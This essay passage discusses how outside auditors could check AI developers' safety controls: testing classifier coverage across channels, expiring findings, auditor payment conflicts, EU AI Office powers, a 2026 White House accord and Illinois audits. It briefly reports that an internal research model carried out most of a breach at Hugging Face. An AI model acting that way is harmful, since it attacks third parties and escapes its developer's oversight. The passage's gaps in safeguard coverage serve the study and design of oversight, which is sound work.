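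Anthropic itself didn't know about the gap, so deception was not the difficulty in its case. An auditor at the second level might have found the gap by sending test requests through each channel, but could have missed it by only asking managers whether the classifiers were on. For this sort of failure, how the auditor uses the access matters more than the level of access.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a change of model or settings can make a conclusion misleading within days. This would be demanding, because somebody has to write down the assumptions and build monitoring that detects when one fails.

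How to pay auditors is the least settled part of the proposal. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The proposal includes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A developer that failed an audit would face consequences mainly if insurers, government buyers and others refused to deal with it. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would insure them, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know what auditors lack.

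### Legal duties and a voluntary accord

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to check a developer's controls. A developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which commits it to adequate cybersecurity for its models and to giving the office its framework. The office is publicly funded and can demand documents and evaluate models itself. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, which is enough to change a decision about a launch. But the rules may miss models that never reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal research model that carried out most of that attack.

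In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Unless the companies agree otherwise, each can decide what its auditor sees, and each will presumably pay its auditor. The people who receive a bad finding would be free to ignore it, although a written finding would make it harder for a board committee to claim later that it didn't know.

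Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors may test live systems or only read documentation, whether developers can replace an auditor they find too strict, and whether anyone must fix the problem by a set date after a failed audit.

A developer can already arrange the most useful part of an audit by contract. The auditor picks a few channels, sends test requests through them and reports the results directly to the board's safety committee. Staff must not know in advance which channels will be tested, and the auditor needs a complete list of channels, which should include any platform run for contractors.
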